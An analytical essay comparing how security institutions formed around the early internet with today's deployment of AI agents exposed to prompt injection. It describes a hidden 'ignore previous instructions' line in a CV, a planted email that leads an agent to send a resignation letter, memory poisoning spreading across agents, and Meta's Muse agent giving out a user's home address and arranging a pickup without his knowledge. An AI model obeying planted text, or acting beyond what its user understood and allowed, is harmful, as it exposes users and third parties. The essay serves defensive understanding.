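# How institutions formed around early internet insecurity, and what they teach about deploying AI agents

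## Why was the early internet put to use before it was secure?

The internet began in 1969 as a US Department of Defense research project and spread to universities, companies and the public over the next 25 years. Its designers and early users knew about many of its security weaknesses and used it anyway. The institutions that now manage those weaknesses came later: teams that respond to break-ins, rules for reporting software flaws, and firewalls that filter traffic entering and leaving a network. Some of these took years to work, and some weaknesses took decades to fix or were never fixed. Companies are now deploying AI agents with known weaknesses too, so this history is relevant to whether, and how soon, similar institutions will form around them.

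A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. Each operator has to install it, so a flaw can stay open on many machines long after the maker has fixed it. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in material an agent reads, such as an incoming email, and the agent obeys it as if its user had written it. An accepted risk is a known weakness that people decide, openly or by default, to live with so that they can use a system now. Accepting a risk openly is quite different from accepting it by default, and the early internet has examples of both.

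### A small network of people who knew one another

The first network, the ARPANET, was named after the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which wanted research sites to be able to share their computers. The computers people worked on were called hosts. Each host connected to a smaller machine called an Interface Message Processor (IMP), which the engineering firm BBN designed and built. The IMPs cut messages into packets and found a path for them to the destination. Hosts and IMPs cooperated by following protocols, which are agreed rules for how machines format and exchange messages. In 1983 the network switched to the two protocols that the internet still uses. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries single packets across any mix of networks. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which runs in the hosts, makes sure that all the packets arrive and puts them in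 order.

The ARPANET community was tiny. Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019), a history that draws on interviews with the engineers, gives four connected sites at the end of 1969, 15 in 1971 and 37 in 1973. Few institutions qualified to join. David Walden, who worked on the IMPs at BBN, remembered that if someone at a site had misbehaved, others would have pointed it out and the employer would have fired that person. Access to networks began to widen in the 1980s. In 1981 the National Science Foundation gave four institutions $5 million for CSNET, a network for computer science departments, and from 1985 it opened its own network to all federally funded researchers.

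Software of the period was also designed on the assumption that users of neighbouring machines could be trusted. On Berkeley Unix, an operating system that many universities ran in the 1980s, an administrator could list other machines as "trusted" hosts. Anyone logged in to a trusted host could then log in to the local machine without typing a password. The local machine identified the trusted host by its network address and accepted the username that host supplied. This saved a lot of typing, but it also gave an intruder on one machine a way into every machine that listed it as trusted.

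### The warnings were older than the network

In April 1967, two and a half years before the first ARPANET message, Willis Ware described many ways a computer shared by many remote users could leak information. Ware worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), he explained that an eavesdropper could tap the communication lines or pick up the machine's electromagnetic radiation. An operator could replace the program that supervises the system with a rigged one. A maintenance engineer could learn how the protections worked and rewire the machine to bypass them. A clever user could get far enough into the software to leave a private way back in. Ware also considered reusable passwords a poor idea because others could discover them too easily.

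At the same conference, Petersen and Turn (1967) proposed remedies in *System Implications of Information Privacy*: one-time passwords, radiation shielding, and systematic checks on hardware, software and staff. They thought it possible to build systems in which the cost of protection rises in proportion to the amount wanted.

Ware's comparison of military and civilian systems is the part of his paper that matters most for the later history. Military users work under regulations and penalties, so a designer can treat their discipline as one of the safeguards. A civilian network that serves many companies has no common authority, so he argued that its designer cannot rely on users' good will. He allowed an exception where everyone belongs to the same organisation. He also expected that owners of private data would pay for protection only against the threat as they saw it, and that they might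 settle for something simple. Leaking a small amount of private data, he wrote, might be "an acceptable risk". He added that networks would inevitably become international, and that a foreign government might then take a professional interest in them.

Willis Ware then chaired a Defense Science Board committee on the same problem, and the committee reported in 1970. In *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, Ware (2000) recalled that the report stayed classified until RAND republished it in 1979. He credited it with launching computer security inside the Defense Department and eventually elsewhere. So for most of the 1970s, engineers without a clearance could read the 1967 paper but not the report. The 1967 paper addressed a problem that had already come up in practice. *Computer Security, Part 2* (Yost, 2016) cites research by the historian Thomas Misa showing that the National Security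 Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence service) and the System Development Corporation built shared computers in the early and mid 1960s that had to keep users with different clearances apart.

The ARPANET got its own warning in December 1973. It came as a Request for Comments, or RFC, one of the numbered memos in which the network's engineers publish standards and argue about them. Bob Metcalfe (1973), in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, gave three reasons why the network was open to attack:

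- Sites had been used to controlling who could physically reach a machine, and had not adjusted to remote users. People still chose passwords such as their initials or the host's name spelled backwards.
- A type of IMP known as a TIP let anyone with a terminal and a telephone dial in, and did not ask who was calling. The phone numbers circulated freely.
- Some people enjoyed breaking into systems, and everyone knew that it was easy.

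These problems were already occurring. In the preceding weeks, someone had crashed at least two major hosts in suspicious circumstances, and two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the password that gave full control of a third system. Metcalfe suspected that the number of violations was larger than anyone knew, and growing.

The memo shows that individuals could already get into the ARPANET if they had a phone number to dial. Peter Denning, a computer scientist who later helped to set up CSNET, told Xconomy, "It was closed. You couldn't get in," but that was true only of institutions that wanted a connection.

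### What the designers put first

The best evidence of what the designers cared about is a paper by one of them, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, states one fundamental goal, which was to connect networks that already existed and make effective shared use of them. Below it stand seven further goals, in order of importance:

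1. Communication continues when networks or gateways (the machines that join networks) fail.
2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It works over many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can each manage their own part.
5. It is cost effective.
6. Connecting a new host takes little effort.
7. It is possible to account for the resources that people use.

Clark insisted that the order of the goals mattered and that a different order would have produced an entirely different architecture. Accountability came seventh and last because the network was for military use, and in wartime people care more about getting resources than accounting for them. The designers had it in mind but gave it very little attention early on. Clark thought a commercial network would have reversed the ranking. Accountability in this paper mostly means recording who used how much. That is narrower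 than the ability to trace an attacker, although such records would presumably have helped with tracing too.

The list of goals does not include security, an omission Clark found "somewhat odd" when he added a commentary in 2013. He observed that the original text never hints that someone might cause failures on purpose, even though the first goal, survival in a hostile setting, could be considered a kind of security. He found it difficult to reconstruct the designers' thinking. Security came first in a list of requirements he had drawn up around 2008 for a possible new internet.

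The ranking shaped the network's design. To meet the first goal, the designers kept all essential information about a conversation in the two hosts at its ends, which Clark called "fate-sharing". The gateways between them store none of it, so any number of gateways can fail and the conversation can resume once there is a path again. Clark noted that this places rather more trust in the host, meaning that a host with faulty software would spoil its own users' work. He did not mention the possibility of a hostile host. But a gateway that keeps no record of a conversation also has little basis for judging whether a packet belongs to that conversation.

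The third goal had a similar effect. The designers required little of a network beyond carrying a packet of reasonable size with reasonable reliability, because any further requirement would have meant new engineering for every network that joined. Clark's list of services they chose not to require includes guaranteed delivery, priority ranking and failure reports, but it does not even mention checking who sent a packet. He mentions trust only in one place, where he describes gateways under different managements exchanging routing information without completely trusting one another. He later commented that people understood this to be an important problem in 1988.

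Standards documents show the same gap over a longer period. Brian Carpenter, a network engineer then at the physics laboratory CERN, has recalled that a "Security Considerations" section became normal in RFCs around 1989, but that most of these sections were very weak for many years. In *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, a post to a mailing list on internet history, Barbara Denny (2026) quotes his account of the title phrase. Carpenter traces it to RFC 1311 of March 1992 and adds that authors used it liberally for a long time afterwards. This is a recollection, so the phrase could be older. It was harmless in RFC 1311, a five-page introduction to a new series of labels for standards, but its habitual use let authors satisfy the requirement to consider security with one sentence saying they had not discussed it.

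### Why people accepted the risk

Alex McKenzie of BBN told Xconomy that the engineers who built the network saw it as a prototype and assumed that whoever built a later one would learn from its mistakes. Some of them waited decades for that replacement. Expecting a replacement was a good reason to leave security out of an experiment, but someone had to notice when the network was no longer an experiment.

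People also valued openness for its own sake. The historian Janet Abbate contrasts the internet, where anyone could attach anything at the ends, with the American telephone system of the time, which AT&T controlled centrally while fighting to keep other companies' devices off its lines. This preference for openness decided at least one argument about security. In January 1972, participants in a seminar on operating systems at the University of Colorado discussed whether messages should carry credentials that identify the sender. Denning was in favour, because he could see packets arriving at his computers but couldn't tell who had sent them. He told Xconomy 47 years later that most of the room opposed this "caller ID", and that the view that people have a right to be anonymous won. The seminar did not bind the people who wrote the protocols, so this is limited evidence, but it does show that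 informed people had heard the case for identification and preferred anonymity.

Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the holder of a key can read it, met resistance from the US government. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) describes how, in the late 1970s, a Stanford professor and his graduate students clashed with the NSA over plans to publish their encryption research, at a time when such knowledge was the government's domain. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the agency worked against securing private-sector communications from the 1980s to the mid 1990s, though it sometimes helped to protect particular systems. Steven Bellovin's slides *Why IPsec*, on the later effort to add encryption to the internet, list US export controls among the constraints on the designers. These controls required a licence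 to export technology for keeping messages secret.

According to the same slides, export controls did not cover authentication, the technology for proving who someone is. So the restrictions help explain why messages travelled in readable form, but they do much less to explain guessable passwords, dial-in lines that did not check who was calling, or hosts that admitted users based on their network address. Bellovin lists replacing address-based authentication as one of the aims, which means the practice was still in use.

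Cost was the other obstacle, and probably a large one in the early years. Ware noted in 1967 that satisfactory equipment for secure communication was generally not available outside the military, and that civilian buyers would care more about price. When Bellovin and other engineers set out to encrypt traffic across the whole internet, computers were still too slow to encrypt everything. The engineers therefore aimed to make encryption available everywhere and counted on computers getting faster.

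### Did nobody think about security?

The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that a common account, in which the internet's pioneers trusted one another and never thought about security, is "not wrong, but it's incomplete", and the documents support him.

Paul Baran of RAND included encryption in his 1964 design for a national computer network. Keyed In's *Edges and Ends* (2022), a newsletter on the history of the field, reports that he wanted to encrypt the contents of every message from sender to recipient, sensitive or not, so that a spy could not pick out the valuable ones. A second, cheaper layer would protect the addressing information on each hop. The ARPANET used some of Baran's ideas but left out encryption. The military funders favoured the design, but the civilians who implemented the network had little need for encryption and saw it as added complexity.

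The military then built encryption separately. In 2016 Quinn DuPont and Fidler published a history of the Private Line Interface (PLI), an encryption device that BBN developed for the ARPANET with ARPA's money. According to Fidler, design work began in 1973 and the system was running by 1976. As Yost summarises DuPont and Fidler's work, the PLI sat between a host and the network's switches, called IMPs. It encrypted the host's messages before the IMPs carried them across the network, and a second PLI decrypted them for the receiving host. Vint Cerf, one of the two principal designers of TCP/IP, gave a similar account in *Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley*, a 2018 mailing-list exchange about a book on the internet's military origins. He recalled that all traffic from hosts behind a PLI was encrypted and stayed encrypted as it passed through the IMPs. DuPont and Fidler argue that this set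 a pattern of encrypting data at the edge of the network rather than in its core.

Civilians probably could not have adopted the PLI as it stood. Keyed In notes that it relied on a central authority to hand out keys and decide what to encrypt, which suits an army but not a loose federation of universities. Staff also had to load the keys by hand. Between 1975 and 1980, however, BBN and Collins Radio built a working prototype that distributed keys automatically and could encrypt traffic in an early version of TCP/IP. There was also openly published work on network security. In January 1978 the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement and standards agency, published Cole (1978), *Design alternatives for computer network security*.

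Cases like this one can be compared using three dates: when the weakness was publicly known, when a workable remedy existed, and when the remedy was in general use. The weakness of unencrypted network traffic was publicly known by 1967 at the latest, when Ware described tapped lines. A workable remedy existed for the military in 1976, and perhaps in 1980 as a design that civilians might have been able to run. It was not yet in general use by the early 1990s, when engineers were still discussing how to make encryption available across the internet.

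Bradley Fidler (2017), in *Cybersecurity governance*, argues that the Defense Department separated research on networks from research on network security and restricted the second to military networks. The absence of security on the early internet was therefore "not an oversight, but a necessary compromise". The first half of that is convincing as a description of the department, which had a secure system, knew what it cost, and chose where to use it. It is harder to say whether the compromise was necessary, since part of the necessity came from the government's own secrecy. The department's choice also does not show that the civilian designers made one. If they had consciously traded security away, one would expect Clark's 1988 account of the reasoning behind the protocols to mention it. More likely, the department's division of labour made security somebody else's job, and many people on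 the civilian side then stopped asking about it, though not all of them out of ignorance, since Cerf clearly knew about the PLI.

People weighed some of the early internet's risks against an available alternative. Encryption in the core of the network is the clearest example, and sender identification is a weaker one. Other risks persisted by default. Nobody seems to have argued that guessable passwords or anonymous dial-in lines were worth having, but many sites kept them after Metcalfe described the problem.

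The two kinds also fared differently as the network grew. When someone has made a deliberate decision, people can later check whether the reasons for it still hold. The military did so in 1983 when, according to Xconomy, it judged that the growing size of the network had become a security risk and moved its own computers off the ARPANET to a separate network. The civilian internet also depended on a condition, which Ware had set out in 1967, that good will can serve as a safeguard only while users answer to a common authority. The network came close to meeting that condition when it was a few dozen sites under ARPA contracts. By the mid-1980s, with the National Science Foundation connecting researchers across the country, it no longer came close, but the passwords and trusted hosts stayed as they were. At CERN, Carpenter recalled in the exchange that Denny quotes, elementary attacks began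 in about 1986, mostly over another manufacturer's network protocols. The laboratory appointed its first network security person in about 1988, the year the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the internet.

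## Are the risks of AI agents being accepted in the same way?

Many of the early internet's weaknesses persisted because nobody made a decision about them. The makers of AI agents have been more open. OpenAI and Meta both acknowledged in writing, at launch or soon after, that their agents would remain exposed to prompt injection. They released the agents anyway and let users make much of the choice about what to risk, though many users probably understand the problem far less well than the companies do.

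Warnings about prompt injection came well before products such as OpenAI's Atlas. The term dates from 2022. A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's advisory body on computer security, suggested that it might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, about three years after the term appeared. That interval is slightly longer than the one between Ware's 1967 paper and the first ARPANET message.

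### Why a patch does not remove the weakness

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and a badly written site passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and send the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats that text as a command.

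A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, broken into short pieces called tokens, and repeatedly predicts the next token. In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, an NCSC technical director, gave the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The model may comply, because nothing in its design marks the recruiter's text as instructions and the CV as data.

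Developers can make such an attack less likely to succeed by training a model to give some instructions priority, marking outside material as data, or trying to detect malicious text before the model acts on it. David C objected that these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not itself make one. Blocking particular phrases is especially weak, since an attacker can reword the same instruction endlessly. David C thought there was a good chance that nobody would ever fully fix prompt injection, and advised that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. This judgement is about how current models work, and it doesn't prove that no future model could keep instructions and data apart.

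Patching is also less reliable for a model than for ordinary software, as Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) explain in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*. The three work at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and wrote in response to a US government request for information. A programmer can find the faulty lines in ordinary software, replace them and test the result. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters. Its developer can retrain it, but cannot easily confirm that the flaw is gone or that the fix works in other contexts.

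Prompt injection therefore has only the first of the three dates used to compare cases here. The weakness was publicly known in 2022. As of December 2026 there are partial defences, but no complete remedy equivalent to the parameterised query that could come into general use.

### What the makers acknowledged

When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, its chief information security officer called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and predicted that adversaries would put significant time and resources into making such attacks work on the agent. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the statement on his blog, was glad to see the company acknowledge this openly. Fortune (2025) reported that soon after the launch, several researchers showed how a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent. Brave, which makes a competing browser,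 published research warning that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

Two months later, OpenAI went further in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), comparing prompt injection to online scams and judging it unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the company's own agent. The model drafted a malicious text, sent it to a simulator, and received a record of how the agent would reason and respond. It then revised the text and tried again. It learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed.

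In one demonstration, the attacker placed an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI retrained the model against such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to avoid broad requests, such as asking it to take whatever action their email needs.

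Meta made similar admissions on the day it launched Muse, its personal agent, in September 2026. Sheasha (2026) wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta's staff had been using the agent since early that year. They had given it access to their inboxes, their calendars and a shell (a command line that can run other programs) and let it work unattended, "which didn't always work out as planned". The engineers designed the system assuming that the agent might be under attack. Meta also offered outsiders up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection affecting a single user. The offer suggests that Meta did not expect its defences to hold every time, although paying for reports is also good practice.

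The evidence about other large developers is thinner. Particle News, a news summary site, reports that Anthropic and Google describe the risk as common to the whole sector and best handled with several layers of defence. This one-line summary doesn't establish what either company told customers when it launched an agent. David C credits Microsoft with finding that marking outside material as data makes injection harder, so Microsoft was at least studying the problem.

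### What people have connected to their agents

OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots, three weeks after Muse. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has a computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. It keeps working after the user closes the chat. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that OpenAI proposed using dots for tasks including scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements, budgeting and debugging computer systems.

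On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers and let the dots sign in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves a saved login and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. With the password manager 1Password, the model never receives the password. This protects against password theft but much less against prompt injection, because an attacker who can redirect a signed-in agent doesn't need the password. Under OpenAI's other limits, a dot should ask before making a payment or a booking, and the user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money. The company told users that its defences against hidden instructions reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it".

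Muse connects to email, Facebook, Instagram, and other systems such as a car or a home. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that data about 3.9 billion Meta users could feed the agent's memory.

An agent with this much access can cause trouble without any attacker. Within weeks of the launch, a user named Matt Robb asked Muse to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that someone was coming. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on ones Robb had already given. If he had given them, he evidently hadn't understood what they allowed.

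Some agents have no large company behind them. OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents that act on a user's behalf, became popular in late January 2026 and was soon one of the fastest-growing open-source projects ever, according to Hayum and colleagues. They describe such agents as often insecure and unreliable, yet widely adopted.

### What deploying organisations understand

Companies that build agents into their own products and offices are intermediaries between the agents' developers and the public. David C observed that many security professionals with web application experience misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it works like SQL injection. This mistake is likely to make them look for a product that stops the attack, when the realistic aim is to limit what a successful attack can do.

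Hayum and colleagues recommend that an organisation first ask who can put text in front of the agent, and what would happen if one of those people were hostile. A coding agent that takes material only from trusted employees has fewer openings for attack than an agent that answers customers, browses the web and reads incoming documents. But an employee may still paste unchecked text into a file the coding agent reads. Hayum and colleagues expect that without mature security frameworks, organisations will either be too cautious to adopt agents or adopt them unchecked until a serious breach forces a correction. These are informed judgements, and they don't establish how many organisations carry out such checks before deployment.

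### Comparing the two acceptances

| | Early internet | AI agents in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Engineers and their funders design the network; each site secures its own machines | Makers decide on release and set limits; users and employers decide what to connect |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly the connected sites and their users | Users, and people who never chose to use an agent |
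| How many people are involved | 37 sites in 1973, four years after the start | Up to 3.9 billion Meta users whose data could feed Muse's memory, whether or not they use Muse |
| Money and accounts | Not connected at the start; the network served research | Connected from the start, with some limits on payments |
| Withdrawal | Possible for a site or a whole department | Easy for one user, but not for data and actions already out of the user's hands |

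The people who ran the early network were largely the people who used it, so those who accepted a risk usually knew something about it. OpenAI's approach separates the two groups. The company puts a warning on features whose risks, most often prompt injection, the industry has not yet fully addressed. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* says that some users may be comfortable with these risks and should be able to decide for themselves, and it excludes the labelled features from the company's standard warranties. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* likewise found that OpenAI ultimately leaves the trade-offs to the user.

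If experienced developers misunderstand this risk, a warning icon probably won't explain it to someone who wants help with a calendar, though a label is better than none and adults do accept many kinds of risk. The design also gives users few chances to decide, because approving a login once means accepting the risk for every page the dot opens on that site until the session ends. The makers have accepted the risk openly and in writing, but much of the users' acceptance is by default.

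Other people are exposed to the risks without deciding to accept them. Krištopaitytė points out that Muse's memory may hold information about a user's friends, family and contacts. The early internet had a version of this problem, since an intruder on one machine could move to any machine that trusted it. But an administrator had chosen to trust the other machine, whereas people don't choose to be mentioned in a friend's inbox.

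The ARPANET's users also answered to employers who could dismiss them. OpenAI says it wants people to trust an agent as they would a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend. Willison objected that he would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust, and that an AI system cannot be held accountable in this way. His objection is close to Ware's point that good will is a safeguard only under a common authority. The attacker who plants the text is usually outside any such authority too.

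Withdrawing an agent is still fairly easy. A user can pause or delete a dot and sign it out of every site. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which protects against data theft largely by switching off the features that create the risk, including live browsing, agent mode and deep research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). A maker can also hold a product back. OpenAI launched Dots less than a day after delaying a newer model over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. OpenClaw is harder to recall because people run copies on their own machines. No setting can retrieve an email that an agent has already forwarded to a stranger.

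### Does the older history mislead?

One objection to this comparison is that today's agent makers can learn from the internet's history, unlike the ARPANET's engineers. There is good evidence that they have. Clark's 1988 list of the internet's design goals did not include security. Meta's engineers assumed an attacker from the beginning, kept real passwords and keys away from the agent, and routed its contact with the outside world through a separate program that it cannot override. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) likewise lists a separate check before a dot acts. Central control also helps, because OpenAI could send its retrained model to every Atlas user, whereas a traditional patch protects only the machines whose operators install it.

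The opposite view is that agents are repeating the same history faster. *Agentic AI Security*, a post on a personal blog in March 2026, compares prompt injection to early personal computers, on which programs and data shared memory and any program could overwrite anything. The post also finds that agents such as OpenClaw have the trust, connectivity and ability to execute commands that let the Morris worm spread in 1988. It argues that in March there were still too few connected agents for a worm to travel far. That may be changing, since Meta and OpenAI both launched personal agents in September. Hayum and colleagues cite an experiment in which malicious content placed in one agent's memory took over a network of a million agents after 27 to 31 rounds of paired exchanges. Real networks are less uniform, and cloud agents that run on separate computers should be harder to infect than the Unix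 machines of 1988.

David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous for a different reason: it makes people too optimistic. SQL injection had a complete remedy but still took a long time to fix. People first described the flaw in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few sites had dealt with the risk. Better defaults made the attack rare only after a decade of breaches. Prompt injection has no complete remedy, yet developers are now building language models into most kinds of application. David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if they do not design for prompt injection from the start.

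## How did incident response begin, and how long did it take to work?

Nobody was responsible for coordinating responses to internet security breaches when one program broke into computers across the United States in a single night. The US government announced a response centre 34 days later. Cooperation between teams in different countries took much longer, mainly because their members had to decide which strangers to trust.

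### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, the Morris worm, written by Cornell University graduate student Robert Morris, began to spread among computers running Berkeley Unix and systems derived from it. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response, reports that he had intended a harmless experiment. Most people at the time called the worm a virus, although a worm, unlike a virus, spreads without anyone's help.

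The worm had four ways of getting into a machine:

- Sendmail, a program that handles email, had a debugging feature that let a remote sender mail it a program to run.
- Fingerd, a program that answers questions about a machine's users, did not check the length of an incoming question. An overlong one spilled into neighbouring memory and made the machine run the worm's code.
- The worm guessed passwords, trying the user's own name, the name spelled backwards and a built-in list of 432 words.
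- From a user's account, it could move on to any machine that listed the first one as a trusted host.

According to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an account by two members of the MIT team that analyzed the worm, several people had told Berkeley about the debugging feature behind the sendmail hole during an earlier release of its Unix. Berkeley still left the feature on in the next release. Some sites, including a large project at MIT, had switched it off themselves.

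The worm destroyed no files. Morris had written a check to stop it from infecting the same machine repeatedly, but the check mostly failed, so copies piled up and slowed machines drastically. The slowdown also led people to notice the worm quickly. Experts told the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, that a slightly better version could have erased files or gone unnoticed for weeks (GAO, *Computer Security*, 1989).

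The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) and the MIT account together give the sequence of events, in Eastern time:

- **Wednesday, 5:01 p.m.** Logs at Cornell show the worm starting. It reaches a second machine there three minutes later.
- **9 p.m.** It reaches Stanford and RAND.
- **11:28 p.m.** Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center emails the first warning. (The MIT account has 2:28 a.m. The difference is exactly three hours, so somebody probably confused Eastern and Pacific time.)
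- **Thursday, 3:34 a.m.** Andy Sudduth at Harvard anonymously posts three steps that would stop the worm.
- **5:58 a.m.** Keith Bostic at Berkeley posts the first patch, for sendmail.
- **11:30 a.m.** The Defense Communications Agency cuts the mail links between the ARPANET and the military's MILNET. They stay closed for almost a day.
- **6 p.m.** MIT staff see the worm attacking from a machine whose sendmail was safe, and confirm with Berkeley that it is using fingerd.
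- **10:18 p.m.** Bostic posts a patch for fingerd.
- **Friday, 5 a.m.** The MIT team finishes turning the worm back into readable code. By evening most sites are clean.

Two people knew that the worm exploited fingerd many hours before the people who needed that information. Sudduth's message warned about fingerd, but it took 26 hours to reach MIT because a mail relay was off the network for most of the crisis. At about 8 a.m. on Thursday, Ed Wang at Berkeley independently discovered the fingerd attack and emailed a colleague, who didn't read the message until after the crisis. Meanwhile, many sites had shut off their mail or left the network. Leaving the network stopped the worm but also cut those sites off from the patches. A notice at the MIT Media Lab said that mail would stay off until someone found a cure and a way of "telling everyone how to do it without using email".

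The response worked because the experts already knew one another and telephoned people they trusted. Eichin and Rochlis concluded that "the 'old boy network' worked". Even so, the experts had trouble proving who they were. When the MIT team rang Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange code, the person who answered needed convincing that the callers weren't the attackers. The callers gave him a number he could look up in a public directory, but he never called back.

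Sites outside this circle did worse. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert. Its staff received conflicting advice, got their first patch on Thursday evening, and could not tell which patches worked or who had written them. Berkeley, by contrast, happened to be hosting a Unix workshop that week, and some attendees helped analyze the worm.

### How many machines did it infect?

The usual estimate, that the worm infected 6,000 machines, is based on little evidence. On Thursday night a Boston television crew came to MIT, where staff said that the internet had 60,000 hosts and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's own 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis call that rate "a pure guess". Some reporters explained that the 6,000 came from applying that rate to the whole internet, while others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines. GAO pointed out that other sites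 had different proportions of vulnerable machines, and cited a Harvard researcher who had asked users over the network and estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections. No organisation was responsible for counting the infected machines. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) still gives the figure as about 6,000.

Estimates of the cost varied even more. Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced* reports an industry figure of $96 million, which a Cornell inquiry dismissed as grossly exaggerated, and says that most knowledgeable observers accepted $200,000. The lower figure looks too low, because NASA Ames and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put their own losses at $72,500 and $100,000, which would leave only $27,500 for everyone else. The Harvard researcher's range of $100,000 to $10 million probably reflects the uncertainty best. In May 1990 a judge gave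 Morris three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,000 fine.

### What the post-mortem recommended

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the NSA, brought together more than 75 researchers and administrators to review the attack. Eichin and Rochlis heard about the meeting indirectly at two in the morning and flew out at seven. They noticed that no software vendors were there, although vendors would have to supply many of the patches.

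Those present agreed unanimously on eleven recommendations. The table shows what had been done about each by June 1989, mostly according to GAO. Where it has "none reported", someone may have acted without GAO mentioning it.

| Recommendation | Position by June 1989 |
|---|---|
| A 24-hour coordination centre, backed by the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Partly done: DARPA set up a centre, without authority over sites |
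| An emergency broadcast system using telephone lines | Replaced by backup computer systems for messages |
| A response team with specialist skills | Done: over 100 specialists on call |
| Good relations with the informal network of experts | Begun: the new centre relied on outside experts |
| A single government contact for the press | None reported |
| Standard procedures, including a way to check that a patch is genuine | Not done: GAO still saw a need for a policy on patches |
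| One place to collect reports of infections | Done: the National Computer Security Center designated a bulletin board |
| A role for law enforcement in planning | Begun: the new centre was building ties with the FBI |
| Training for system operators | Planned, along with written guidance |
| Standards for backups | None reported |
| A common set of tools for analysing viruses | None reported |

Eichin and Rochlis doubted that the recommendations would work, and called several of them "motherhood and apple-pie", meaning that nobody could object to them. They were too pessimistic about the response centre, which was running within a month. Their doubts were more justified for work that depended on thousands of separate sites, such as training and backups.

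### Four people and a telephone

On the day of the post-mortem, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of DARPA sent their director a memo on the worm. The memo is attached to the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). They wrote that the research community had historically been willing to accept extra risk in return for more advanced systems, a clear official statement of an accepted risk, though made after the damage. They proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team", led by senior officers and built around elite programmers who would serve in rotation and regard their selection as an honour. They also warned that any formal arrangement had to be at least as efficient as the informal one that had just beaten the worm.

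DARPA set up something much more modest. On 14 November its deputy director for research, Craig Fields, ran into Larry Druffel, who led the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and they agreed to start a response team at the institute. Slayton and Clarke describe a "handshake agreement" under which DARPA and the institute wrote a charter and put Richard Pethia, a programme manager, in charge. The Defense Department announced the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC) on 6 December 1988, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week Pethia had found four people to work on it part-time.

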